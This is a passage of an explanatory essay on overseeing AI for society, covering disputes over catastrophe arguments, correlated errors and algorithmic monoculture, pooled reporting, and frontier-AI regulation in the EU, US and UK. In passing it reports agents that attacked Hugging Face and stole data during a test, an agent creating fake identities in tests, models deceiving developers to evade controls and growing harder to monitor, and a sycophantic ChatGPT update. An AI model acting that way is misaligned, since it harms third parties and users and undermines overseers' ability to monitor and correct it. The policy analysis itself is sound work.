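The most developed opposing view accepts much of the argument. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor published an earlier version of this view in 2025 in *AI as Normal Technology*, for the Knight First Amendment Institute. By "normal" they meant that AI is a technology that can transform society, like electricity or the internet, and not a separate species with a will of its own. In *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor et al., 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor and forecasters who expect far more dramatic change agree that making AI reliably pursue the goals people intend is an unsolved problem.

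They dispute the step from the premises to the conclusion. They think AI's effects are limited less by its abilities than by how slowly people and organisations change. If AI found a promising drug in an afternoon, clinical trials would still take years, because patients have to take the drug and doctors have to see what happens. Kapoor and colleagues want to speed up such trials, but they do not expect intelligence alone to make them unnecessary.

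The same reasoning applies to disasters. A sudden takeover usually depends on recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates AI research to make itself more capable. Kapoor and colleagues take this possibility seriously enough to test it. They see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks where success is easy to verify and its performance on open-ended ones. In their first evaluations of open-ended research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers that frontier agents had written. If that gap persists, AI may keep doing well on hacking tests and mathematics while improving much more slowly at the loosely defined work that taking over a society would involve.

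They also doubt that restraining developers is the best protection. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so a society that relies on a few companies being careful will be unprepared when others are not. They would spread effort over many defences and prioritise resilience, the ability to absorb a shock and recover from it. Excessive caution also harms people. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers.

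This position is strongest against predictions of sudden, total change. It is weaker against warnings about attacks, because the obstacles that slow useful applications do not slow harmful ones equally. A hospital needs trials, approval and training before it can adopt a new treatment, but a criminal who finds a flaw in the hospital's software can exploit it without approval. The sceptics' argument is stronger for biological attacks, because an attacker still has to obtain equipment and make the pathogen.

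Relying on slow institutions for protection also has a drawback, because the ministries and companies whose slowness limits AI's effects would also have to build resilience, and they may build it just as slowly. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that institutions need serious reform and that slowing the pace of change can provide valuable time. On the value of slowing change, they are closer to people who want precaution than the dispute suggests. Kulveit and colleagues would add that institutions may not stay slow, because competition pushes them to hand over decisions sooner than is wise.

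### Attention to present harms

Other critics worry less about how likely a catastrophe is than about the effects of talking about it. Sinha (2026) argues in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* that the terms people use for AI distort their understanding of it, misdirect public concern and derail policy. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi trace today's debates about AI to 1990s science fiction about machines that either eliminate humanity or serve it, and call it a scandal that this vision still shapes the debates.

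The charge is that a legislature has limited time, and if it spends a session on human extinction, it may never get to the benefits software that is wrongly cutting off thousands of people this year. Those people can describe what happened to them, while the victims of a future catastrophe are hypothetical. The charge is also that talk of superhuman machines flatters the companies that sell AI and can feed the race it warns about. Sinha quotes President Trump telling the United Nations in September 2026 that whoever wins "super intelligence" wins. If warnings about AI's power persuade governments that they must build superintelligence first, the warnings make the fourth premise more true.

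None of this shows that any premise is false, because it concerns the consequences of making the argument. A warning can have bad consequences and still be correct. The premises also do not mention superintelligence. The data stolen from Hugging Face and the gym customer's lost place are harms that have already happened, and they are evidence for the second premise even if one dismisses superintelligence as science fiction.

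Some remedies serve both concerns. In an interview with Brangham (2026) about the July incidents, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, called for a legal duty to follow best practices as they evolve, such as monitoring agents and making sure that test environments are closed, with criminal liability for companies that neglect this and cause harm. People can support such a duty without believing that AI could cause extinction. But other measures serve only one concern. An audit of a bank's lending software will not stop a biological attack, and an inspector can only do one of the two jobs on a given day. The critics are right to ask what share of public money and attention a speculative danger should get, and saying that society can worry about both does not answer that question.

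### How small a probability justifies precaution

The answer to the critics' question depends on what a precaution costs and how well it works. Let *p* be the chance of a catastrophe in a given year, *H* the loss it would cause, *r* the share of the risk that the precaution removes, and *C* what the precaution costs that year. The precaution is worth its cost if *p·r·H* > *C*, which means

*p* > *C* / (*r·H*).

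The table gives the smallest yearly probability that would justify each of three levels of spending, assuming each level removes a tenth of the risk. The assumed loss from extinction is 8 billion lives at $1 million each, or $8,000 trillion, not counting future generations.

| Yearly cost of the precaution | Catastrophe costing $10 trillion | Catastrophe costing $100 trillion | Human extinction |
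|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 800,000 |
| $20 billion | 1 in 50 | 1 in 500 | 1 in 40,000 |
| $500 billion | 1 in 2 | 1 in 20 | 1 in 1,600 |

The superforecasters' 0.38 per cent, spread evenly over the years from 2022 to 2100, comes to about 1 in 20,000 a year. On these assumptions, even this sceptical estimate is high enough to justify spending $20 billion a year to reduce the risk of extinction. The AI experts' 3 per cent comes to about 1 in 2,600 a year, which is too low to justify a cost of $500 billion. Independent testing and better monitoring could cost far less than $20 billion. A long halt to AI development could easily cost more than $500 billion in lost benefits, so its supporters would have to show that the risk is higher, that a halt would reduce it by more than assumed here, or that future generations should be counted.

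The probabilities in the table depend heavily on the assumption that a precaution removes a tenth of the risk. If it removes only a hundredth, each probability has to be ten times as high, and the superforecasters' estimate no longer justifies spending $20 billion. Evidence that a safeguard works can therefore matter as much as evidence that the danger is real, and it is usually easier to collect.

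The formula is unreliable if there is no limit on the size of the losses people can enter. Someone who places a high enough value on humanity's whole future can use a made-up probability to justify any expense. One protection is to require an account of how the harm would happen, with some evidence for each step, which the four premises are meant to provide. Another is to count the harm that precautions do. A delay may postpone a cure, and a rule that only three companies can afford to follow may concentrate power in them.

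Resilience is easier to justify because it also helps in disasters unrelated to AI. Suppose a country spends $20 billion a year on detecting outbreaks early and saves an average of $15 billion a year in natural epidemics. The risk from AI then has to justify only the remaining $5 billion. If early detection would prevent an AI-related catastrophe costing $10 trillion, the annual probability needed to justify the spending falls from 1 in 500 to 1 in 2,000.

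## Why does checking single decisions not protect society?

Two AI systems can wrong the same number of people on average and still pose very different dangers to a society, because one system's errors may happen separately and the other's all at once. A reviewer who sees one file at a time cannot tell which kind of system made the decision.

### Independent errors and shared flaws

Suppose banks use AI for a million loan decisions a year, and each decision has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, independently of the others. The software will make about 10,000 wrong decisions a year. That number barely changes from year to year, because its standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is √(1,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 100. The chance of more than 10,500 errors in a year is below one in a million. A government could plan for this by funding an appeals office that handles 10,000 cases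 a year.

Now suppose the software makes no independent errors but has a 1 per cent chance each year of a flaw that spoils every decision. The average is still 10,000 wronged applicants a year. But in 99 years out of 100 there are none, and in the other year there are a million, whose appeals would take the same office a century to hear.

Routine checks are good at catching independent errors but often miss a common-cause failure, in which one flaw produces many errors at once. If 1% of decisions are wrong and the errors are independent, an auditor who checks 1,000 decisions will find about ten mistakes and can estimate the error rate from them. If the software instead has a hidden flaw triggered by an event such as a recession, she will usually find nothing before that event and may conclude that the software is perfect.

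Real systems fall somewhere in between. Let *n* be the number of decisions, *p* the error rate and *ρ* the correlation between the errors in any two decisions, where 0 means they are unrelated and 1 means they always occur together. The variance of the total number of errors, which is the square of its standard deviation, is then

*n·p*·(1 − *p*)·[1 + (*n* − 1)·*ρ*].

For a million decisions, a correlation of only 0.01 between errors raises the standard deviation of the number of errors from 100 to about 10,000, so a year with 20,000 wrongful decisions would not be unusual. In a sample of 100 files, the same correlation raises the standard deviation only from 1.0 to 1.4 errors, which hardly anyone would notice.

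### Algorithmic monoculture

A million decisions can fail together if many organisations rely on one algorithm. Kleinberg and Raghavan examine this situation in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021). The term "monoculture" comes from farming, where it means planting a single crop, which one disease can wipe out.

"Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare" proves that monoculture, in which many firms rely on the same algorithm, can do damage even when the algorithm works as intended. In its model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool, and chance decides which firm picks first. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use a shared algorithm that is slightly more accurate. If both use the algorithm, the firm that picks second has to take the second name on the list. If they rank separately and disagree about who is best, the second firm gets its own first choice,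 who is on average better than a second choice. Each firm may gain by adopting the algorithm, whatever its rival does, but both can end up with worse hires than if neither had adopted it. The loss disappears if the algorithm is accurate enough, since with a perfect ranking the firms would hire the two best candidates.

Buying AI models from different companies helps less than one might expect, because the models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers that hundreds of models gave to multiple-choice questions. In a set of 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a set of 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Some of this agreement may only mean that certain wrong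 answers are more plausible than others. But more accurate models agreed on their mistakes more often, even when they came from different companies and had different designs, so as models improve, a larger proportion of their remaining errors may be shared.

Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If the firms ranked people independently, only 0.3 per cent of applicants (0.75²⁰) would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 per cent got none. Some were presumably a poor fit for the job, but the gap is very large.

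A newer experiment, *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026), separates good judgement from shared bias. It tested ten recent models from different providers before and after post-training, the stage that turns a raw model into a usable assistant. Post-training made the models better at choosing qualified applicants. It also raised the share of applicants rejected by every model from 5.6 to 17.3 per cent, and made the models 3.6 per cent less likely to call back older applicants. An auditor who tested one model might let a bias of that size pass. But the share of applicants rejected by all ten ranged from 12.2 to 21.7 per cent depending on their age, race and sex, and age explained most of the difference.

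*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) adds evidence from real hiring, using records of 4.2 million applications to 156 employers that all used the same vendor, pymetrics. Its algorithms scored people on how they played online games, and employers typically rejected those the algorithms did not recommend. Among people who applied for ten positions, the algorithms turned down 4 per cent for all ten, more than chance would predict. In a simulation, applicants needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1 per cent, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent. The researchers also reanalysed an earlier study that had sent 83,000 applications to 108 large American companies. There, the rate of rejection everywhere was almost exactly what independent decisions would produce.

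Shared components do not always lead to shared failures. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) found that models trained on the same data generally failed the same people more often than models trained on separate samples, although their error rates were nearly identical. But image models built on one general-purpose model failed together less often than models trained from scratch, contrary to the researchers' prediction. A regulator therefore can't infer a common weakness just from knowing which products share a supplier, and somebody has to compare the products' results. Waiting for better models may not help either, since *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023) found that improvements to individual models mostly left the pattern of shared failures in place.

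Critics question how much harm monoculture does. If 100 firms each have one vacancy, they will hire 100 people whether they use one algorithm or many. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) argues that, without evidence, nobody should expect varied algorithms to produce much lower unemployment, and that they can also exclude the same group in many different ways. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) finds no grave risk to overall welfare in the hiring markets it models. In Kim and colleagues' simulations, applicants who found jobs got ones they liked better when all firms used the same model, because the few applicants the model favoured had several offers to choose from.

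These are good objections to the claim that monoculture destroys jobs, but they leave two problems. First, they don't address who is left without a job. Someone who loses one job to a rival can apply for another, but if every employer rejects them for the same reason, they lose the chance to take part in working life as an equal, as Bommasani, Creel and colleagues argue. Second, the objections assume a fixed number of places, so they don't apply to cases like medical diagnosis, where no other patient gains a diagnosis when a hundred hospitals miss the same illness.

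### What pooled reports can reveal

Reviewers who miss almost everything can still expose a widespread flaw if somebody combines their findings. Suppose a flaw wrongs 1,000 applicants, and each reviewer has a 1 per cent chance of flagging a bad file. If those chances are independent, the probability that the reviewers flag none of the files is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004 per cent. With 100 bad files it is 37 per cent, so combining findings is most useful when the harm is widespread.

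Somebody has to collect the flags, because the ten or so that arise may each come from a different bank. A bank that sees only one odd case has no reason to suspect the software.

The collector then has to tell real flags from false alarms. If reviewers also wrongly flag one in 1,000 correct decisions, a million decisions will produce about 1,000 false alarms, and nobody will notice ten more. The pattern appears only when someone sorts the flags by the right group. Suppose all 1,000 wronged applicants are freelancers, and freelancers sent in 5,000 applications. An analyst would normally expect five flags from freelancers but finds about 14, which would happen by chance less than once in 1,000 years. But if she checks 200 groups of that size, she has about a 13 per cent chance of finding at least one equally unusual count that is due to chance.

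Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, developed a statistical test for this problem. It compares each group's share of the reports with its share of the system's users, and requires stronger evidence as the number of groups grows. They applied it to American reports of heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination. The test identified men aged 18 to 29 as a group at risk after 34 to 111 reports, depending on the settings. They ran it in hindsight, knowing which side effect to look for, so a real investigation might have taken longer.

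Problems with loans were much harder to detect. In simulations based on real American mortgage refusals, the test needed from 60 to almost 30,000 reports on average to raise an alarm, and in some runs it had raised none after 40,000. The test's results also depend on who complains. When the researchers assumed that people with the weakest finances complained most, one version of the test flagged groups whose true risk of an unjustified refusal was only 5 per cent above average.

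The calculation also assumes that reviewers have different blind spots. If there is a 50 per cent chance that a flaw is of a kind no reviewer has learned to recognise, there is at least a 50 per cent chance that nobody flags it, however many files they read. This matters in practice because companies increasingly use one AI model to check another. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) gives the example of one model that accepts 10 per cent of false claims and another that accepts 5 per cent. If their errors are independent, 0.5 per cent of false claims will get past both models, but if they are not, up to 5 per cent will.

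Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models, using each model's internal activity to read its judgement of whether claims were true. Pairing models from different families instead of the same one reduced the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With another way of reading the models, that share rose slightly. Choosing a more accurate checker helped more than choosing one from a different family.

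Finally, whoever finds the pattern needs the power to stop the system, or a way to reach someone who has it. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) contrasts two American reporting systems. Health agencies search vaccine reports for side effects that occur unusually often, then investigate and issue warnings. The consumer finance agency forwards each complaint to the bank concerned, which must answer it. Academics have found worrying trends in those complaints, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or legislation that resulted.

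Without a formal system, a company's response to a problem depends a great deal on how much attention the problem attracts. In April 2025 an update made ChatGPT agree with users so readily that it encouraged some of them to stop taking their medication. Complaints spread on social media, and OpenAI withdrew the update after about a week. Other users seemed to develop delusions over weeks of conversation. Their stories appeared on Reddit and in magazines, but OpenAI had not responded as publicly when Dai and colleagues first wrote about them. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that this slower problem was also harder to fix, because there was no single update to withdraw.

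### Harm that is invisible or irreversible

Pooling reports helps when each person has a small chance of noticing a harm, but it achieves nothing when that chance is zero. A voter whom an assistant has nudged towards one party believes she made up her own mind, so even five million voters like her will send in no reports. An overseer would have to look for this harm directly, for example by asking the assistant the same political questions thousands of times and comparing its answers.

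Averaging can hide a pattern even when the records are complete. The pymetrics algorithms recommended 52.5 per cent of Black applicants and 58.3 per cent of white ones, a ratio of 0.90. American guidelines call for scrutiny when that ratio falls below 0.8. But when Bommasani, Bana and colleagues examined each position separately, about one in ten fell short of that standard for Black applicants, and those positions received 26 per cent of all applications from Black people. A rejected applicant could not have known this, and neither could an official who saw only the overall rates.

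Reports may also arrive too late. Suppose a faulty update harms 200 people a day, one in 100 of them reports it, and an agency needs 14 reports before it acts. Those 14 reports come from the 1,400 people harmed in the first seven days. If each report arrives 30 days after the harm, the agency acts on day 37, when the update has harmed 7,400 people. A bank can reopen 7,400 loan applications, but a hospital cannot fully correct 7,400 missed cancers, because some of the tumours will have spread.

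Some disasters have no early cases to report. An engineered pathogen needs to escape only once, and a court may be unable to rerun an election months after the winner has taken office. The closest substitutes are near misses, such as the fake identities that an agent created during AISI's tests in July 2026. Near misses can reveal a danger before it harms anyone, but only if the organisation involved notices and reports them. Otherwise, overseers have to act before release, based on test results rather than evidence of actual harm.

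### Smuha's three legal obstacles

Courts could in theory help protect society, since a lawsuit over one decision can expose a practice that affects thousands. European law relies heavily on individuals to bring such cases, and Smuha identifies three reasons why it often fails to protect society from AI.

She calls the first the knowledge gap problem. People often don't know that an AI system has harmed them, and those who suspect it can rarely prove it. A freelancer who gets a refusal letter cannot see the files of salaried applicants with the same income.

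The threshold problem arises when the harm to each person is too small to justify the cost of a case. If an insurer's software overcharges a million customers by €30 each, the insurer gains €30 million, but no customer loses enough to make hiring a lawyer worthwhile. A collective lawsuit can solve this by spreading the cost, but someone must first discover the overcharge.

The egocentrism problem is that people may accept a practice because they gain from it personally. A customer might let her bank analyse her messages in return for a cheaper loan. Her consent makes it harder for anyone else to object on her behalf, but the bank can use what it learns from her data to judge or influence people who never consented.

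Such people are the hardest for the law to protect, because they have no case of their own to bring. Societal harm also tends to appear late and build up from many small contributions. Smuha notes that it can be unclear how responsibility is divided between the makers of different components, between departments of one organisation, and between all the organisations that use similar systems.

Smuha bases her proposed solution on environmental law. A factory's smoke may do too little damage to any one neighbour to support a lawsuit, so European law does not rely on neighbours alone to protect clean air. Authorities must assess large projects in advance and let the public comment. An independent agency monitors the environment, and members of the public can challenge some decisions without showing that they were harmed. Smuha acknowledges a weakness in the comparison, which is that inspectors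 can measure smoke but have no agreed instrument for measuring damage to the rule of law. She suggests dividing such interests into more concrete parts, as existing rule-of-law indices do.

### Oversight for individuals and for society

The two kinds of oversight differ in what overseers examine and how they can respond. Regulators, AI safety institutes and other bodies could do the work described in the right-hand column.

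| | Oversight for individuals | Oversight for society |
|---|---|---|
| Who is harmed? | An identifiable person, such as a rejected applicant | Many people at once, or everyone who depends on an institution, including people who never used the system |
| What do overseers watch? | One output, file or action | Patterns across cases, organisations and years, and the components that systems share |
| Who can see the harm? | The person concerned, or a reviewer with independent information | Someone with pooled records or the means to test the system directly |
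| When must they intervene? | Before the decision takes effect, or while it is still reversible | Before release if the harm is irreversible, and otherwise before it spreads |
| What remedy exists? | An override, an appeal, a corrected record or compensation | Withdrawal or redesign of the system, and public enforcement that does not depend on one person's claim |

Many cases involve harm to both individuals and society. A Robodebt recipient could dispute her own debt, but the unlawful income averaging also affected hundreds of thousands of others. In such cases, a reviewer who corrects very few files may still help reveal a pattern by reporting them.

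The two kinds of oversight can also interfere with each other. Suppose the banks recheck the ten freelancers' files that reviewers flagged, approve the loans and close the complaints. The other 990 freelancers never learn that anything was wrong, and the evidence of a common flaw stays scattered among ten sets of closed files. A regulator who compared those files could order the software company to correct its model. That would protect next year's applicants but would not give the 990 their loans. To help them, the banks would have to run the old applications through the corrected software and write to everyone whose result had changed.

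## Who can oversee AI on society's behalf?

The regulator who compared the freelancers' files could act only because somebody had sent them to her and because the software company had to obey her. Anyone who oversees AI for a whole society likewise needs to see what the systems are doing and be able to stop them. The companies that build frontier models are best able to do both, but they also profit from the models. Public bodies have less reason to ignore problems, but they usually have less information and act later.

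### Developers

A developer's engineers can read a model's training data, its test results and the logs of agents at work. They can end a training run, refuse to release a model or cut off a service within minutes. But if the company has published a model's weights, the numbers that make it up, it cannot recall the copies other people hold.

Many frontier developers have written safety frameworks that set out in advance when they would use this power. A typical framework lists dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and sets a threshold for each. The company tests every new model against the thresholds. If a model reaches one, the company promises to have particular safeguards in place before it releases the model or, in stricter versions, before it trains the model further. But the same company decides whether the model has reached the threshold and whether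 the safeguards are good enough, and it can rewrite the framework.

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company had delayed pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, for its next frontier model. This went further than a framework usually does. The start moved from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to safety projects. No incident prompted the decision, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). The announcement came 11 days after Anthropic's shares began trading, following a record offering that raised $81 billion,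 so new shareholders did not prevent the delay.

How much Anthropic's six-week delay of one training run achieves depends on its purpose. The AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, wants to put off superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the group's estimate that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The effect is small because Anthropic's staff can keep researching better methods while the run is delayed.

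Amodei said the aim was to gain time to improve security and alignment, which means making a model's behaviour match what people intend. If 100 people each do six weeks of safety work that they would not otherwise have done, that adds up to more than 11 years of work for one person. At present, only Anthropic can judge whether that work makes the next model safer.

Another of Anthropic's measures may matter more. Gangwar (2026) explains in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* that the company will wait 14 days before it uses a new model to improve later ones. Lifland estimates that such a wait, if kept up while AI takes over AI research, would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which Lifland expects would delay the full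 automation of AI research by about two months and that of nearly all office work by about three and a half to five months. These figures are medians from a model with very wide ranges, and they rest on the generous assumption that the wait applies to every small improvement.

OpenAI made a different proposal on the same day. Two of its leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, suggested that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). The limits would change over time, and a developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before exceeding a limit. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

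The difficulty is measuring how capable a model is. OpenAI's chief scientist suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of eight means that, on average, the model's predictions are as uncertain as a choice among eight equally likely words, so lower is better. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Kaplan also expects that using it would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success at tasks.

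An agreed limit would correct the main weakness of Anthropic's delay, which is that rivals can carry on. But it would need a measure that the companies accept and somebody to check their figures. In an earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) conceded that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom. The companies' answer so far has been another promise, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which the White House and some leading developers released in October 2026. It is voluntary and meant to lead to a standard for self-regulation. In a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) welcomes much of the commitment but finds that other questions about governing frontier AI remain unanswered.

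### The EU's AI Office

The EU has turned some of these promises into duties. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, and so carries systemic risk, if its developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it. The Commission can also designate models below that threshold. Under Article 55, the developer of such a model must:

- evaluate it, including by attacking it to find weaknesses
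- assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level
- record serious incidents and report them without undue delay
- protect the model adequately against cyberattacks and theft

A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how to do this. Signing is voluntary, but a company that signs can use the Code to show that it complies with the Act. Every signatory must examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, such as threats to fundamental rights, but the Code largely leaves it to them to identify these. Slow harms, such as growing dependence on one company's model, therefore get less attention than weapons. Signatories must file a first report on a serious incident within two to 15 days, depending on the harm.

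The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these developers, has been able to enforce the duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself or through independent experts. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to reduce it, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

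According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions in November about their recent safety incidents. It asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what each company had since changed. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

The questions show how much the office depends on the companies it supervises. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running inside OpenAI, so OpenAI held most of the evidence. Three European civil society groups complained in an open letter, which Uuk summarises, that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify figures such as the computing power behind a model, and to follow up its questions with evaluations, fines and removal from the market if necessary.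 The office can take a model off the European market, but it cannot make an American company stop running the model on its own computers in the United States.

Article 14 requires that a person be able to understand, override and stop a high-risk system. Article 55 has no equivalent duty; it covers evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports and security. The closest equivalent is the Code's category of loss of control, which covers people losing the ability to direct, modify or shut down a model. A signatory must assess that risk and decide who in the company is responsible for it, but it does not separately have to show that this person could shut the model down in time.

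Article 14's requirement that people be able to stop a system would suit an assistant with a billion users much better than its requirement that they be able to override individual answers, because nobody can do that at such a scale. The law could require a named officer with authority to withdraw a model, regular rehearsals of a withdrawal, and a fallback for the hospitals and banks that depend on the model. Without the fallback, the officer would be tempted to wait, like the bank manager who has too few staff to replace the software.

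### California and New York

California's law on frontier models, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), has applied since January 2026. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains that the state trusts developers to choose their own precautions, because they have most of the expertise, but requires them to disclose what they do so that public bodies can check it. The law is meant to produce evidence for better rules later. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. New York's is the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025.

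| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Presumed above 10²⁵ operations; the Commission can add others | Above 10²⁶ operations, with the heaviest duties for developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Much as in California |
| Main duties | Evaluate the model, reduce risks, report incidents, secure the model | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model; report incidents | Much as in California |
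| Deadline for reporting an incident | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code | 15 days, or 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Highest penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is more | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| In force | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

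For a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue, a 3 per cent penalty is $1.5 billion, while California's $1 million fine is 0.002 per cent of revenue, or about ten minutes of sales. The fine can also hurt a company's reputation, and a developer may commit several violations, but the money alone would not persuade a large company to delay a release.

Neither state can stop a model under these laws. The bill New York's legislature first passed would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Hochul signed it only after agreeing with lawmakers on amendments that brought it close to California's law, which has no such ban.

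SB 53 mentions meaningful human oversight only in its definition of "catastrophic risk" and does not require developers to provide it. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. One way a model can do so is by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

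California's officials may also hear about fewer incidents than one would expect. Loss of control over a model is reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls can be reportable even if nobody is injured, but not if it happens during an evaluation. The agents in the Hugging Face attack injured nobody and were taking part in a test, so OpenAI could argue that it had no duty to tell the state. Ziosi and colleagues want California to ensure it receives enough information on serious incidents. The law already requires large developers to regularly send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models.

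Congress could override both laws. An attempt in 2025 to block state AI laws without any federal replacement failed. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court, though an executive order cannot repeal a state statute. A federal override, or pre-emption, was still only a proposal in early December 2026, when *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discussed the latest versions. Newer bills at least offer some federal regulation in exchange. Mowshowitz quotes with approval Amodei's view that a federal law should mostly be "a floor rather than a ceiling", leaving states free to demand more.

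### An emergency order from Washington

The United States government has shown that it can take a frontier model offline without a law written for that purpose. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models to any foreign person, including its foreign employees. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by shutting the models down for everyone. The public regained access to Fable 5 on 30 June.

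Rasser (2026) recounts the events in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*. Amazon's security researchers reportedly found a way past the models' safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive told the Treasury Secretary. The order followed within about a day. According to Anthropic, the letter gave no details of the security concern. It remains unclear whether anyone independent had checked Amazon's findings.

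The legal basis was also doubtful. The government relied on export controls, but the software doesn't leave the country when a foreigner uses a model on an American server. An Anthropic customer sued within two weeks.

The government could stop a model used around the world, but it had no settled way to find out whether it should. The order may have prevented serious harm, but if the danger was not real, millions of people lost a service because of one company's report about another company's product. Rasser proposes a permanent agency to review the security of frontier models, with emergency powers defined by law and proportionate remedies. For example, it might order a developer to disable one capability while the agency checked a claim.

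### Government testers

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is the agency closest to Rasser's proposal in technical skill, but it has none of the proposed powers. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that AISI has found dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models before their release. AISI can warn the developer, the government and the public, but it cannot make a company hand over a model, fix a fault or postpone a release.

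AISI's access to models has always depended on developers' goodwill. *MPs on AI* (Rowe) reports that in 2024 a committee of MPs found the institute had been unable to test some developers' models, despite an agreement at a summit the previous November. A year later, an MP asked whether the government would give AISI statutory powers. The minister answered that existing regulators should regulate most AI systems where people use them (Clark, 2025, *AI Security Institute*). That approach is reasonable for loan software, which a financial regulator understands, but it does not help with a flaw in the underlying model, because the flaw may reach banks, hospitals and power companies before any of their regulators sees it.

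In September 2026 the White House asked the leading developers to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews. AISI regained access after 17 days. No developer had been in a dispute with the institute, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that it can no longer take its access for granted.

In November the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed ten gaps in Britain's arrangements. Its report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), emphasises that AISI is not a regulator. Voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that AISI will see a model before release, hear about an incident, or prevail when it disagrees with a company about a risk. The missing measures include compulsory access to models, independent checks on companies' safety claims, mandatory incident reports, and the power to restrict or halt a model's use.

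The institute's two directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, also warned the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, in a letter they sent on 29 November 2026 and the institute published the next day, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). Burnham read parts of it to a parliamentary committee, and Byrne's *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026) includes the transcript. De Zoete and Burnikell believe, while remaining "highly uncertain", that AI's capabilities could grow faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. They note that companies already use AI to build their next models, which is speeding up development. They also see "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for substantially more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

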